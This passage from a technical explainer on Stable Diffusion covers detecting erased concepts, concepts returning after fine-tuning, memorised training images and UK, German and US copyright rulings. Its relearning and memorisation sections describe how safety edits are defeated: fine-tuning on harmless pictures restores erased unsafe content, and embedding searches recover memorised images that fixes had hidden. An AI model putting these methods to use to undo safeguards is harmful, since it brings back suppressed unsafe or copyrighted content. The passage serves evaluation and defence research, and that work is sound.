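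Deng and colleagues tested TRACER on version 1.5 with 12 editing methods and a list of 1,000 object names. They counted a result as correct only if it included every erased object and no others. With one erased object, TRACER was correct every time. Its lowest accuracy on version 1.5 was 94%, for five objects erased with ESD and for ten erased with ConceptPrune. It also worked on version 3, on two video generators and on artistic styles. TRACER worked as well on STEREO, which withstood most of Lu and colleagues' probes, as on the other methods.

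Comparing pictures from the two models worked much less well. Even when Deng and colleagues specified how many objects ESD had erased, this method found 82% of them when there was one and 16% when there were five. This is probably because edits also damage neighbouring concepts. If a model gets worse at drawing both bicycles and motorbikes, its pictures don't show which of the two was the target.

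TRACER detects the edit, so its success is no evidence that the concept remains in the model. Even if an edit removed every trace of churches, the edited model would still differ from the base model, and the difference would probably still point to churches. TRACER also doesn't give anyone a new way to draw churches, because using it requires the base model, which can already draw them.

The names themselves can be sensitive, however. Deng and colleagues give the example of a company that erases certain people's likenesses to protect their privacy, where the edited weights could reveal who those people are. They did not test this case because the editing methods they tried on faces damaged other content too much for a fair evaluation, so it is uncertain how well TRACER would identify a person. TRACER could also serve users, since a company that quietly suppresses a political symbol in its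 version of an open model would have trouble hiding this from anyone who can compare the weights.

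## How further training brings concepts back

The probes in the last section did not change the edited weights, but people who download a model often change them by fine-tuning the model on their own pictures. A concept is reachable if the edited model already draws it for some input. Relearning means that further training produces a new model that draws the concept from a direct request. This can happen by accident, even when none of the new pictures show the erased concept.

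### Training on other things

In *Unstable Unlearning* (2024), Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues tested seven editing methods on version 1.4 and three of them on version 2.1. In separate tests, they erased three objects (cars, ships and birds), 100 celebrities, Iron Man, and several kinds of unsafe content. They then fine-tuned each edited model on harmless pictures from the same broad category. They used a few dozen pictures of things like trout, bees and roses for the objects, and 250 pictures of ten other famous people for the celebrities.

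The table shows how often a detector found the erased content in pictures from version 1.4, before and after the fine-tuning. SDD works much like ESD, and EraseDiff also fine-tunes the model. SHS and SalUn first pick out the weights that matter most to the concept.

| Edit | Three objects | 100 celebrities | Iron Man | Unsafe content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 19% → 99% | 14% → 95% | 0% → 10% | 55% → 84% |
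| SDD | 0% → 36% | 56% → 97% | 0% → 10% | – |
| EraseDiff | 0% → over 99% | 0% → 69% | 0% → 37% | 32% → 88% |
| SHS | 40% → over 99% | 8% → 89% | 0% → 13% | 40% → 85% |
| SalUn | 83% → 91% | 36% → 94% | 0% → 10% | 84% → 87% |
| MACE | 5% → 3% | 4% → 39% | 10% → 27% | 28% → 32% |
| UCE | 2% → 3% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 65% → 67% |

Some of these edits had failed before the fine-tuning began. SalUn still drew the objects 83% of the time. UCE's steady 65% on unsafe content is no achievement either, because the researchers chose prompts for which the original model's pictures were unsafe at least 70% of the time. (SDD has no figure there because the edit left the model unable to draw anything.)

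The celebrity results are the most convincing. Pictures of ten people can't teach a model what a hundred others look like, so the returning faces must have come from the weights. When a learned embedding brings a concept back, the embedding itself may have supplied it, but that is hardly a concern here. However, the training was more closely related to the test than it sounds. Its captions included "A portrait of" followed by a name, the same wording as one of the test prompts, so the model was being trained to respond to that kind of request with a recognisable face.

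With ESD, the concepts came back more strongly when the researchers had erased more of them at once. The other six methods showed no such pattern. Suriyakumar and colleagues also found that erased objects sometimes appeared when the prompt hadn't mentioned them, such as a car in a picture of an aeroplane. They consider this even more worrying, but it happened for fewer than 1% of 2,000 prompts with every method.

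### A gradual return

In *The Illusion of Unlearning*, George, Dasaraju and colleagues (2025) tracked how erased concepts returned during further training. They took edited copies of version 1.4 and fine-tuned them on ten concepts in turn, with 50 pictures of each. When the erased concept was golf balls, the sequence ran from closely related concepts, such as golf clubs and tees, to distant ones, such as piano keyboards. They generated the training pictures with version 3 and used a classifier to remove any that showed the erased concept. Using a different model was sensible, because training on pictures from the unedited version 1.4 might itself have made the edited copies more like the original.

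The table shows how often the classifier found the erased object in images generated from prompts for it. Receler, a method the earlier comparisons did not cover, adds small modules to the model and trains them against prompts that bring the concept back.

| Erased object | Edit | Before | After 4 concepts | After 7 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golf ball | ESD-u | 0% | 34% | 53% | 54% |
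| Golf ball | MACE | 0% | 11% | 15% | 15% |
| Golf ball | UCE | 1% | 1% | 10% | 11% |
| Golf ball | Receler | 0% | 0% | 1% | 4% |
| Dog | ESD | 18% | 91% | 98% | 100% |
| Dog | MACE | 28% | 21% | 17% | 49% |
| Dog | UCE | 0% | 0% | 10% | 5% |
| Dog | Receler | 0% | 8% | 19% | 22% |

According to the abstract, concepts revive even with "general or unrelated prompts". This sequence only weakly supports that claim, because the concepts most closely related to golf balls came first, and golf balls had almost fully returned in the ESD model before it was trained on the last three concepts.

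George and colleagues counted a concept as revived if the classifier found it in at least 30% of pictures and the average CLIP score was within 0.02 of the original model's. Requiring both makes some edits look more resistant than they were. With Receler, the share of pictures in which the classifier found nudity rose from 0% to 61%, but the CLIP score stayed slightly too low, so the edit counts as having resisted revival.

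### Why concepts return

The usual explanation is that an edit is small, so the edited weights stay close to the originals and most of what produced a church is still there. Further training then moves the weights again, and some of that movement undoes the edit. If $L_{\text{erase}}$ is the loss that the edit reduced, one step of ordinary training with step size $\alpha$ changes it by about

$$-\alpha\,\nabla L_{\text{train}}\cdot\nabla L_{\text{erase}}$$

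When the two gradients point in roughly opposite directions, this quantity is positive and the erasure weakens. *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Aladawi, Alam and Karray, 2026) attributes this explanation to George and colleagues, but prints the condition with the opposite sign.

In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) found that small image classifiers resisted relearning better the farther an unlearning method had moved their weights from the original values.

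How much an edit leaves in the model can't fully explain how well it withstands fine-tuning. UCE leaves most of the base model untouched, and in Lu and colleagues' tests a learned embedding brought its erased objects back more often than for any other edit. Yet UCE is among the edits that fine-tuning disturbs least. Of the two versions of ESD, ESD-x was far easier to get around with a learned embedding, but it held up better under fine-tuning when Aladawi and colleagues repeated the ten-stage test. Van Gogh's style returned at the sixth stage with ESD-u and never with ESD-x, while golf balls returned at the first stage with ESD-u and the fourth with ESD-x.

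The earlier two-dimensional example of UCE suggests what is missing. Training on a picture whose caption has the embedding $x$ changes the value matrix by

$$\Delta W=-\alpha\,g\,x^{T}$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the error with respect to the matrix's output. The output for "church", with embedding $c$, therefore changes by $-\alpha\,g\,(x\cdot c)$. "Village green" is at right angles to "church", so $x\cdot c$ is zero, and no amount of training on village greens affects how this matrix handles "church".

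The edit also damaged the output for "castle", because its embedding points in the same direction as that of "church". Training on pictures of castles repairs this damage, but the matrix can give "castle" its old output only if its first column returns to (1, 0). That change also restores the old output for "church", even though the training included no pictures of churches.

If real models behave similarly, an erased concept returns when training on new pictures repairs something else that the edit damaged. UCE's formula explicitly preserves other phrases, which leaves less to repair. ESD does more damage to neighbouring concepts, and erasing a hundred celebrities at once presumably damages many other faces. One could test this conjecture by checking whether erased concepts return faster when the edit did more damage to the things in the fine-tuning pictures.

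Suriyakumar and colleagues offer a proof instead, for a simplified model that predicts the noise as $Wx_t$, where the noisy picture $x_t$ is the clean one multiplied by $\sqrt{\alpha_t}$ plus random noise multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}$. They assume that the edit has set $W$ to zero along the concept's directions. Fine-tuning then pushes $W$ along those directions again, and they conclude that some return is inevitable whenever the training gradients overlap with the concept. The proof shows less than that. If $P$ is the projection onto the concept's directions, the gradient there is

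$$P\,\nabla L=-2\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,P$$

whatever the new pictures show. Noise runs in every direction, so a model that ignores some directions predicts it badly and training corrects this. If the new pictures have no content along the concept's directions, the fully trained $W$ treats everything there as noise and removes it, which is the opposite of drawing the concept. The proof also can't explain how old knowledge comes back, because it assumes the edit left none.

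*An Illusion of Unlearning?*, a similarly titled paper on classifiers, suggests another way concepts could return. It finds that many unlearning methods mainly misalign the network's last-layer features with the classifier that uses them. If the features survive, a little training could realign the two. An edit to cross-attention may do something comparable in an image generator by disconnecting a word from visual knowledge the model still has.

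### What fast relearning proves

After MACE had erased ten celebrities, 20 training steps on pictures of other people were enough to start bringing the celebrities back. The speed of relearning is an imperfect measure of what an edit left behind, though, because further training can also teach a model something it has never seen, as it did with version 1.4 and Sprigatito.

The better measure is how much training the edited model saves compared with a model that never learned the concept:

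$$S=1-\frac{n_{\text{edited}}}{n_{\text{never}}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of training steps each model needs to draw the concept equally well. Suppose an edited model draws churches again after 40 steps. If a model trained without churches needs 50, the saving is only 20%, and the edit removed most of what made churches easy to learn. If the other model needs 400 steps, the saving is 90%, and the edit mostly hid what the model had learned.

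This comparison matters most when someone restores a concept deliberately. *Erased or Dormant?* (2025) reports that light fine-tuning brought back objects erased with UCE and ESD in high quality, and takes this as a sign that the deeper representations survived. According to Shi and colleagues, one of its two approaches teaches the model from a few examples. Those examples carry information about the object, so a model that had never seen it could learn from them as well. (For an edit of a public model, deliberate restoration is also rarely necessary, since the unedited weights are available.)

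When the concept returns by accident, whether a control is needed depends on the training pictures. Portraits of ten other people would not teach any model a hundred missing faces. But a model that had never seen a golf ball might draw something close to one after training on golf clubs, tees and driving ranges. In the two-dimensional example, training on castles would give "church" the same output even if the matrix had never linked that word to anything.

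In their tests on Stable Diffusion, Suriyakumar, George and Aladawi and their colleagues compared edited models with the original, not with one trained without the concept. Siddiqui and colleagues included that control because their classifiers were small enough to retrain. They tried to make a model forget some unusual pictures of aeroplanes, and its accuracy on them fell to around 50%. Fine-tuning it on only the remaining training pictures brought its accuracy back to nearly 100%. A model trained from the start without the unusual aeroplanes stayed at 50% after the same fine-tuning, so the recovery must have come from traces that unlearning had left.

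The difference disappeared for typical aeroplanes, which a model can recognise after seeing other aeroplanes. The experiment therefore shows that a network can keep traces of particular training images and recover them without seeing those images again. It is less direct evidence about a broad concept like churches, and it measures recognition rather than image generation.

### Edits designed to survive fine-tuning

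Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Resilient Safety-driven Unlearning for Diffusion Models against Downstream Fine-tuning*, found that models edited to avoid unsafe content could become almost as unsafe as before after training on entirely harmless pictures. Their method, ResAlign, prepares for this by simulating the fine-tuning while it edits. It minimises

$$L_{\text{harm}}(\theta)+\alpha R(\theta)+\beta\left[L_{\text{harm}}(\theta')-L_{\text{harm}}(\theta)\right]$$

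where $\theta$ is the edited weights and $\theta'$ the same weights after simulated fine-tuning. $L_{\text{harm}}$ is lower when the model is worse at drawing the unwanted content, $R$ measures damage to everything else, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the balance. Suppose one edit has a harm score of 0.05, rising to 0.60 after fine-tuning, and another has 0.10, rising to 0.20. An ordinary method prefers the first. With $\beta=1$ and equal damage elsewhere, ResAlign prefers the second, because 0.10 + 0.10 is less than 0.05 + 0.55.

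The difficulty is to work out how a change in $\theta$ affects $\theta'$, which would normally mean keeping track of every step of the simulated training. ResAlign instead treats $\theta'$ as the best compromise between fitting the new pictures and staying near $\theta$:

$$\theta'=\arg\min_{w}\left[L_{\text{train}}(w)+\tfrac12\lVert w-\theta\rVert^2\right]$$

Only the end point then matters, and a few quick calculations give the gradient. The method also varies the pictures and training settings so that the model resists more than one kind of fine-tuning.

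Li and colleagues report that ResAlign stayed safer than earlier methods across many datasets and fine-tuning techniques, even when some of the fine-tuning pictures were harmful. An earlier defence, *Leveraging Catastrophic Forgetting to Develop Safe Diffusion Models against Malicious Finetuning*, brought only slight improvements in their tests and made ordinary pictures noticeably worse. ResAlign's main limitation is that its compromise formula assumes fine-tuning stays close to the starting weights, which longer training may not do. In their theoretical argument for why it works, Li and colleagues also treat fine-tuning as a small random change to the weights, but the experiments on concept return suggest that ordinary training changes them in particular directions that undo edits.

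Aladawi and colleagues instead add a short hardening step to an already edited model. They choose concepts that look like the erased one, such as pearls and eggs for golf balls, and record the main directions in the U-Net's activations when it draws them. They then train the model a little further, removing from each update the part along those directions. The table compares this with Meta-Unlearning, which simulates relearning attempts and makes related harmless concepts break down when someone tries to make the model relearn the erased one. Each cell gives the stage at which the concept returned and the classifier's highest rate over the ten stages.

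| Concept erased with ESD-u | No defence | Hardening step | Meta-Unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh's style | Stage 6, 71% | No return, 29% | Stage 7, 35% |
| Golf ball | Stage 1, 75% | Stage 4, 40% | No return, 23% |

The hardening step took about six minutes and Meta-Unlearning about two hours. The paper concludes that hardening suits styles and Meta-Unlearning suits objects, but it bases this on only one style and one object. The Van Gogh style counted as "no return" under hardening because it peaked at 29%, just below the 30% threshold. The figure for Meta-Unlearning, which counted as a return, was not much higher at 35%. Hardening delayed the return of golf balls from the first stage to the fourth, but George and colleagues had found that golf balls erased with ESD-u also returned at the fourth stage, without any defence.

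The projection constrains only the hardening updates, and anyone who fine-tunes the model afterwards can move the weights in any direction. So, contrary to the paper's claim, its geometry doesn't guarantee that the erasure will survive later fine-tuning. The lower rates in the table are evidence that hardening helped in these tests, but it did nothing for golf balls erased with ESD-x, which returned at the fourth stage under every setting tried.

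Siddiqui and colleagues took the most direct approach, pushing the unlearned weights far from the originals. In their classifiers, this resisted relearning much better than existing methods, while TAR, a defence designed for language models, did not improve on the unlearning it started from. Applying the same idea to Stable Diffusion could damage its images of unrelated objects, as gradient ascent did.

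## Copyrighted characters, artists' styles and memorised images

A cartoonist might complain that Stable Diffusion imitates her style, draws her best-known character, or reproduces one of her published cartoons almost line for line. These complaints need different remedies. Her style runs through all her work and overlaps with other cartoonists' styles, so removing it completely from the model would damage theirs too. Her character is more distinctive, but it appears in thousands of different pictures, and deleting any one of them from the training data changes little. The reproduced cartoon is a single file, and a good fix would stop the model from copying it without affecting anything else. Copyright law generally protects individual pictures and often distinctive characters, but not styles.

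### Near-copies of training images

*Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (Carlini, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) showed that Stable Diffusion 1.4 had memorised some of its training images. The researchers took the 350,000 most duplicated images in the training data and gave the model each one's caption 500 times, with different starting noise each time. This should normally produce 500 different pictures, so when at least 10 were nearly identical, the researchers compared them with the training image. They confirmed 94 near-copies with a strict numerical measure, and checking by eye brought the total to 109, or about one in 3,200 of the images tested.

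Most of these images appeared at least 100 times in the training data. The training formula suggests why duplicates matter. Suppose a caption always comes with the same picture, whose compressed form is $z_0$. Training mixes the picture with noise $\epsilon$, so that $z_t=\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,z_0+\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$. A network that has memorised $z_0$ can then work out the noise exactly:

$$\epsilon=\frac{z_t-\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,z_0}{\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}}$$

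Memorising the picture therefore reduces the error for that caption to zero, which general knowledge of churches or bicycles can't do. But memorising uses some of the network's limited capacity, and it lowers the total error most for pictures that appear often. A picture with 100 copies appears 100 times in each pass through the data.

The figure of 109 is hard to generalise. Carlini and colleagues searched where they expected to find memorised images, so the rate across all 160 million training images is probably far below one in 3,200. But *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) points out that their method relies on captions and a searchable training set. The method would miss an image that the model reproduces only for text other than its caption.

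They suggested removing duplicates before training, or training in a way that limits how much any single image can influence the weights. They also proposed planting made-up images, called canaries, in the training data to see whether a model memorises them. The survey *Responsible Diffusion* (2025) reports that removing duplicates reduces memorisation, but that canaries may underestimate leaks in models that leak little.

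Removing duplicates doesn't solve the problem completely. Ryan Webster found in 2023 that newer systems, including version 2.0, still reproduced training images, often as what he called templates, which are mostly copied but vary in some details. For example, a shop might photograph the same phone case in 50 patterns, and removing exact duplicates would leave all 50 photographs in the training data. For version 3, Esser and colleagues removed near-duplicates as well. In tests on small models trained for the purpose, this cut the number of apparently memorised images to about a fifth.

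Nobody knows exactly how much less the newer versions memorise. *Finding Dori* (Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2025) reports that version 1.4 is the only model with a comprehensive public list of captions that trigger memorised images. A shorter list for a newer version could mean that it memorised less or that fewer people have searched for such captions.

### Switching off a few neurons

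Retraining a model without the duplicates is expensive, so researchers have looked for the parts of a trained network that hold a memorised image. *Finding NeMo* (2024) introduced NeMo, a method that searches the value matrices of cross-attention. Each row of such a matrix computes one number from the text, and the method calls this row a neuron. NeMo finds neurons that respond unusually strongly to a memorised caption, checks how much each one contributes to the copying, and sets the rows responsible to zero.

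Another method adapts Wanda, a technique for shrinking language models, and removes individual weights from a different part of the network. It scores each weight by multiplying its size by the strength of the signal that reaches it. A weight of 0.5 with a signal of 4 scores 2.0, so the method removes it before a weight of 2 with a signal of 0.3, which scores 0.6. The standard setting compares the scores with those for an empty text, then removes the top 1%.

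Both methods stop most of the copying when someone enters the original caption. Kowalczuk and colleagues, including some of NeMo's developers, tested whether the model could still produce the images. They started from the caption's embedding and adjusted it for 50 steps to reduce the usual training error on the memorised image, without changing the model's weights. The table gives the share of memorised images that the model could still reproduce in at least one of ten attempts.

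| Version | Fix | With the original caption | With an adjusted embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | None | 98% | – |
| 1.4 | NeMo | 20% | 99% |
| 1.4 | Wanda | 0% | 72% |
| 2.0 | None | 100% | – |
| 2.0 | NeMo | 6% | 100% |
| 2.0 | Wanda | 0% | 53% |

An adjusted embedding contains 77 × 768 = 59,136 numbers and the compressed picture only 16,384, so the embedding is large enough to hold the picture itself. Kowalczuk and colleagues therefore ran the same search on images that the model had not memorised, and after 50 steps it reproduced almost none of them. Copying an arbitrary image took more than 500 steps, whereas with NeMo applied, a single step brought back 73% of the memorised images. Most tests of erased concepts lack this kind of control, and the comparison is strong evidence that these fixes remove an image's usual trigger but leave the image in the weights.

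The choice of probe mattered here too. UnlearnDiffAtk, a prompt search that researchers use to recover erased concepts, failed to recover the memorised images, so someone who relied on it alone would have concluded that the fixes worked.

Kowalczuk and colleagues also argue that memorisation is spread across the network rather than stored in a few neurons. They ran 100 searches for the same image, each starting from a random embedding. All 100 succeeded, ending at points scattered across the embedding space. The resulting activations differed about as much as those for captions of different memorised images, and the weights Wanda would have removed varied considerably with the embedding used.

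This is good evidence against fixes that start from one caption, but weaker evidence about where the image is stored. Many of the 59,136 adjustable numbers in each embedding may have little effect on the picture. Those would keep their random starting values and produce different activations whatever the network was drawing. All the embeddings could still rely on a few weights that neither method found. Removing 10% of the weights with Wanda eliminated the memorised images but also badly damaged the model.

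Their own remedy is closer to STEREO's. It repeatedly searches for embeddings that trigger the memorised image and fine-tunes the whole U-Net to produce similar pictures from them instead of copies. Afterwards, the search could recover only 2% of the memorised images in version 1.4 and 6% in version 2.0, and the quality of ordinary pictures did not fall. The test used the same kind of search as the training, so the result may somewhat overstate how well the remedy works.

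After concept erasure with ESD, the search still recovered 98% of the memorised images. ESD worked from the caption, which is only one of many triggers for an image. A more thorough edit of the same sort could remove too much, such as the model's ability to generate cars when the aim was to stop it from copying one photograph of a car.

### Why artists' names stopped working in version 2.0

Users of version 1 often added an artist's name to a prompt to get a particular look. Greg Rutkowski, a Polish painter of dragons and battles, was a favourite. After version 2.0 came out in November 2022, many users complained that his name and others had lost most of their effect, and some assumed that Stability AI had removed the artists' pictures. Emad Mostaque, then the company's chief executive, said the company had not filtered out artists and that the new text encoder was the cause.

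Version 1 used OpenAI's CLIP, while version 2.0 used OpenCLIP, which its developers trained on LAION's public data. If the encoder gives two artists' names the embeddings $c_A$ and $c_B$, the values that cross-attention computes from them differ by

$$W_V\,c_A-W_V\,c_B=W_V\,(c_A-c_B)$$

When two artists' names have almost the same embedding, they also produce almost the same values, however many pictures by each artist the U-Net trained on. Suppose a quarter of the pictures are by artist A and the rest are by artist B, and the best prediction for one number in a noisy grid is 0.30 for A's pictures and 0.10 for B's. If the encoder gives both names the same embedding, the prediction with the lowest error is 0.25 × 0.30 + 0.75 × 0.10 = 0.15 for both. Either name then leads to the same mixture of styles, mostly B's.

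OpenAI's encoder may have separated artists' names better because its training data contained more captioned artwork. This is plausible, but outsiders can't check it because OpenAI never published that data. Stability AI also trained a new U-Net for version 2.0 and filtered the U-Net's training data more strictly, and either change could have weakened the model's ability to imitate artists' styles.

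The filter for sexual content probably removed some art. A threshold of 0.1 would catch many paintings of nudes, so it might well weaken the style of a painter who specialised in them. The filter is a much worse explanation for the weakening of Rutkowski's style, because his paintings of dragons should mostly have passed it. Verma and colleagues' results also count against the idea that artists were removed in general, since version 2.1 could still imitate artists who had enough images in the training data.

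So the new encoder was probably the main cause, at least for artists whose work the filter didn't target. Training a U-Net on the version 2.0 data with the old encoder would test this. An easier test, which requires no training, would be to prompt both versions with a description of an artist's brushwork, colours and usual subjects, but not the name. If version 2.0 did about as well as version 1 on the description but much worse on the name, it would have kept the style and lost only the link between the name and the style. Losing that link helps protect artists from imitation by people who type their names, but it doesn't stop someone from describing the style or fine-tuning the model on a few of the artist's pictures.

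### Characters without their names

Luxi He, Yangsibo Huang and colleagues found in *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them* (2024) that image and video generators, including Stable Diffusion XL, drew well-known characters from descriptions that never named them. Two generic words were sometimes enough, so users can get a protected character without meaning to.

A model does this when one character dominates the pictures that fit a description. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a description $d$ leads to the character $k$ is

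$$P(k\mid d)=\frac{P(d\mid k)\,P(k)}{P(d)}$$

If 1,000 training pictures fit the words "cartoon robot with a bow tie" and 700 of them show the same famous robot, a model that has learned these proportions will draw that robot about 70% of the time. Guidance may raise that share. An obscure robot shown in only 10 of the 1,000 pictures would appear 1% of the time, so a user would practically need its name to get it.

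The most famous characters are therefore the hardest to suppress by blocking names. He and colleagues found that rewriting prompts, as OpenAI's DALL-E does, was not enough alone but worked better when combined with negative prompts. Both measures work only if whoever runs the program applies them. An edit to the weights would have to cover descriptions of a character as well as its name. Removing duplicate images from the training data wouldn't help, because the model learns a character from many different pictures.

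It is less clear how much of a character such edits leave in the model than how much of an everyday object they leave. Shi and colleagues recovered relatively few of the erased characters and styles they tested, though a different direction brought several styles back.

### Getty Images v Stability AI

Courts have begun to consider whether a model's weights contain a copy of the works it trained on. The most detailed answer about Stable Diffusion so far is the High Court of Justice's *Getty Images -v- Stability AI* (2025). According to CMS's *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2026), Getty, a picture agency, claimed that the training data for the first version of Stable Diffusion included 12 million of its photographs, videos and illustrations, 7.3 million of them copyright works.

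Getty dropped its main copyright claims late in the trial. According to the judgment, as quoted by the law firm Wiggin (2025), it did so because there was no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom and because Stability AI had blocked the prompts behind the disputed pictures. A claim of secondary infringement remained. Under UK law, a person infringes copyright by importing or distributing an "article" that they know, or have reason to believe, is an "infringing copy". An article made abroad counts as an infringing copy if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright.

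Getty accepted that the weights do not store its pictures but argued that this didn't matter, because making the model had involved copying the pictures. Stability AI replied that an "article" must be a physical object and that an "infringing copy" must contain a copy of the work.

Mrs Justice Joanna Smith agreed with Getty that an article can be electronic, since authors would otherwise lose protection whenever people trade copies as files. But she rejected the rest of its argument. In an earlier case, a memory chip had counted as an infringing copy only while it held the copied data. She concluded that Stable Diffusion's weights had never held any copied data and were "purely the product of the patterns and features" learned in training.

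Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025), a comparison by another law firm, quotes the technical evidence the judge accepted. LAION-5B takes up about 220 terabytes, roughly 64,000 times the size of the 3.44-gigabyte weights, so the weights can't store all the training images. That doesn't rule out storing a small number of them. The 109 images that Carlini and colleagues recovered would take up about 3.6 megabytes as compressed grids with two bytes per number, or about a thousandth of the size of the weights.

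The judge accepted that memorisation can happen, for example with watermarks that appear on many images, but she found no evidence that the model had memorised any of the works in the case. The judgment therefore leaves open how a UK court would treat weights from which someone had recovered a particular photograph.

Getty succeeded only on its claim about watermarks. Some earlier versions of Stable Diffusion had produced images with recognisable "iStock" or "Getty Images" watermarks, and the judge found a limited infringement of Getty's trade marks. Stability AI argued that its users were responsible. The judge disagreed, calling the company "the only entity with any control in any meaningful sense" over whether the watermarks appeared.

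Mondaq reports that the judge refused Stability AI permission to appeal on trade marks but let Getty appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy". She said this question had "potentially far-reaching ramifications for AI models", according to Tobitt (2025). Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* reports that Getty was due to argue it before the Court of Appeal in November 2026.

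### The Munich rulings

A week after the Getty judgment, a regional court in Munich reached a different conclusion about language models. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, had sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known authors. ChatGPT reproduced large parts of the lyrics in response to simple requests, and the court ruled out chance because the lyrics were too long and complex.

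OpenAI argued that its models don't store lyrics and only reflect patterns learned from all the training data. The court replied that the technical description made no difference because the lyrics were "reproducibly contained in the model", even if only as probabilities. It relied on European case law under which something can be a copy if people can perceive the work with technical aids.

German and EU law let people copy works to analyse them, under the text and data mining exception. Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*, explains that the court applied this exception to copies made while preparing the training data, but not to lyrics memorised in the model. The court reasoned that learning about grammar or word choice is analysis, but keeping a whole song goes beyond it. The court also held OpenAI responsible for the outputs, because the company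 had chosen the data and run the models.

The same court extended this reasoning to music in July 2026, when it ruled largely for GEMA against Suno, a company whose models generate songs. Bristows reports that the court found that versions of the model on German servers contained memorised works, because short, open-ended prompts could reconstruct much of those works. The court's order also covers altered versions of the songs (Munich Regional Court I, 2026). OpenAI's case was still under appeal in August 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026).

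Taylor Wessing considers the Getty and OpenAI rulings largely compatible and attributes their difference to the evidence. That seems mostly right, since GEMA proved that the models reproduced particular works, while Getty conceded that the weights stored none of its works. But the Munich court also inferred from the outputs that the model contained a copy, without asking how it was stored, and it is unclear whether the High Court would have done the same.

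The EU's highest court has not settled the matter. *CJEU Advocate General Outlines Copyright Limits for AI News Summaries* (McDermott, 2026) reports that Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the court, gave an opinion in November 2026 in its first case on generative AI. Such opinions don't bind the court.

### Andersen v Stability AI

Cartoonist Sarah Andersen and two other artists sued Stability AI, Midjourney and DeviantArt in the United States in January 2023. Their case comes closest to addressing whether Stable Diffusion's weights contain copies of artists' pictures. In August 2024 Judge William Orrick allowed their main copyright claims to continue, including the claim that the model itself infringes. He said the model might contain their works as mathematical representations, and that being stored in this form did not rule out a claim at that stage.

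The artists cited research on memorisation and a remark by Mostaque that Stable Diffusion compressed 100,000 gigabytes of images into a two-gigabyte file. They took the difference in size as a sign of compression, while the experts in the Getty case took a similar difference as proof that the model could not store its training data. The difference in size doesn't establish whether the model stored a particular picture, which requires a direct test.

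The 2024 ruling let the artists gather evidence but did not decide whether their allegation is true. In Kadrey v Meta, another American case, the judge did not analyse the weights as copies either. The judge considered how much text a language model could reproduce, but only as evidence of harm to the market for the books. New cases have followed, including one by Evox Productions, which alleges that Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt used at least 100,000 of its car photographs for training, according to Law360's *Stability And Runway Trained AI On 100K Car Pics, Suit Says*.

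### Copies and retained concepts

A model can retain a concept without containing a copy of any protected work. A model that has learned an artist's brushwork from 500 paintings may imitate the artist convincingly without being able to reproduce any of them. On the High Court's reasoning, that model's weights contain no copy, and the Munich court would find one only if the model reproduced a particular work.

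A memorised image satisfies both ideas as long as its caption produces it. This is less clear after a fix like NeMo, because the image is still in the weights and an adjusted embedding can recover it, but a user who types the caption usually gets something else. The Munich court's phrase "reproducibly contained" might well cover this, since technical aids can make the image visible. But the lyrics in that case came back after simple requests, so the court didn't have to decide how much technical help can be used to recover a work.

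There has to be a limit on how much searching can count as evidence that the weights contain a copy of an image. Kowalczuk and colleagues could make Stable Diffusion reproduce arbitrary images with a long enough search, and these could include photographs taken after its training ended. A court could ask for the same control as a researcher, comparing the effort needed to reproduce the disputed image with the effort needed for an image the model had never seen.

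A model can draw a famous character in a new pose and setting, and the picture may infringe copyright even though it matches no training image. The Getty and GEMA rulings concerned specific photographs, lyrics and songs, and do not address whether the weights of a model that can draw a character contain a copy of that character.

Under the argument that Getty took to appeal, a model is an infringing copy because of how its makers produced it, whatever its weights contain. It would remain one even if an edit removed every memorised picture, style and character.

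## The released versions compared

The table lists the main versions of Stable Diffusion. "Checker" means the safety checker.

| Version | Weights released | Text encoder | Filter on the training data | Checker in the files | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | August 2022 | OpenAI's CLIP | None for sexual content | Yes | CreativeML OpenRAIL-M |
| 1.5 | October 2022 | OpenAI's CLIP | None for sexual content | Yes | CreativeML OpenRAIL-M |
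| 2.0 | November 2022 | OpenCLIP | Strict, for sexual images | No | OpenRAIL++ |
| 2.1 | December 2022 | OpenCLIP | Strict, then much looser | No | OpenRAIL++ |
| XL 1.0 | July 2023 | CLIP and a larger OpenCLIP | Not disclosed | No | OpenRAIL++ |
| 3 (Medium) | June 2024 | The same two and T5, a Google language model | For explicit images and near-duplicates; settings not disclosed | No | Research only at first, then Stability AI Community License |
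| 3.5 | October 2024 | The same three | Some filter; what it removed not disclosed | No | Stability AI Community License |

In March 2026, Leng, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *When Understanding Becomes a Risk*, still described 3.5 as the latest version.

The repository for CompVis' *stable-diffusion-v1-4* has a folder for the safety checker, but the one for Stability AI's *stable-diffusion-2-1* does not. People who moved from version 1 to version 2 therefore lost the checker and gained a filter on the training data, neither of which was aimed at violence.

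The documentation also became vaguer. The filter thresholds for version 2.1 are public, but the model card for Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large* mentions only synthetic data and "filtered publicly available data". Elsewhere Stability AI says it has taken "reasonable steps" to prevent misuse. The European Open Source AI Index, which rates how open such releases are, found no training code for 3.5 and a model card mostly about running the model. If 3.5 draws something badly, outsiders can't tell whether a filter removed examples of it from the training data or the model learned it poorly.

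### A withdrawal and a new policy

Runway removed version 1.5 from Hugging Face in August 2024. Eight months earlier, Thiel's report on abuse images in LAION-5B had recommended that hosts stop distributing models based on 1.5 that had no added safety measures, but Runway did not publicly explain the removal. The removal did little to limit access. A later repackaging of the model takes its weights, under the original licence, from another Hugging Face repository named after version 1.5.

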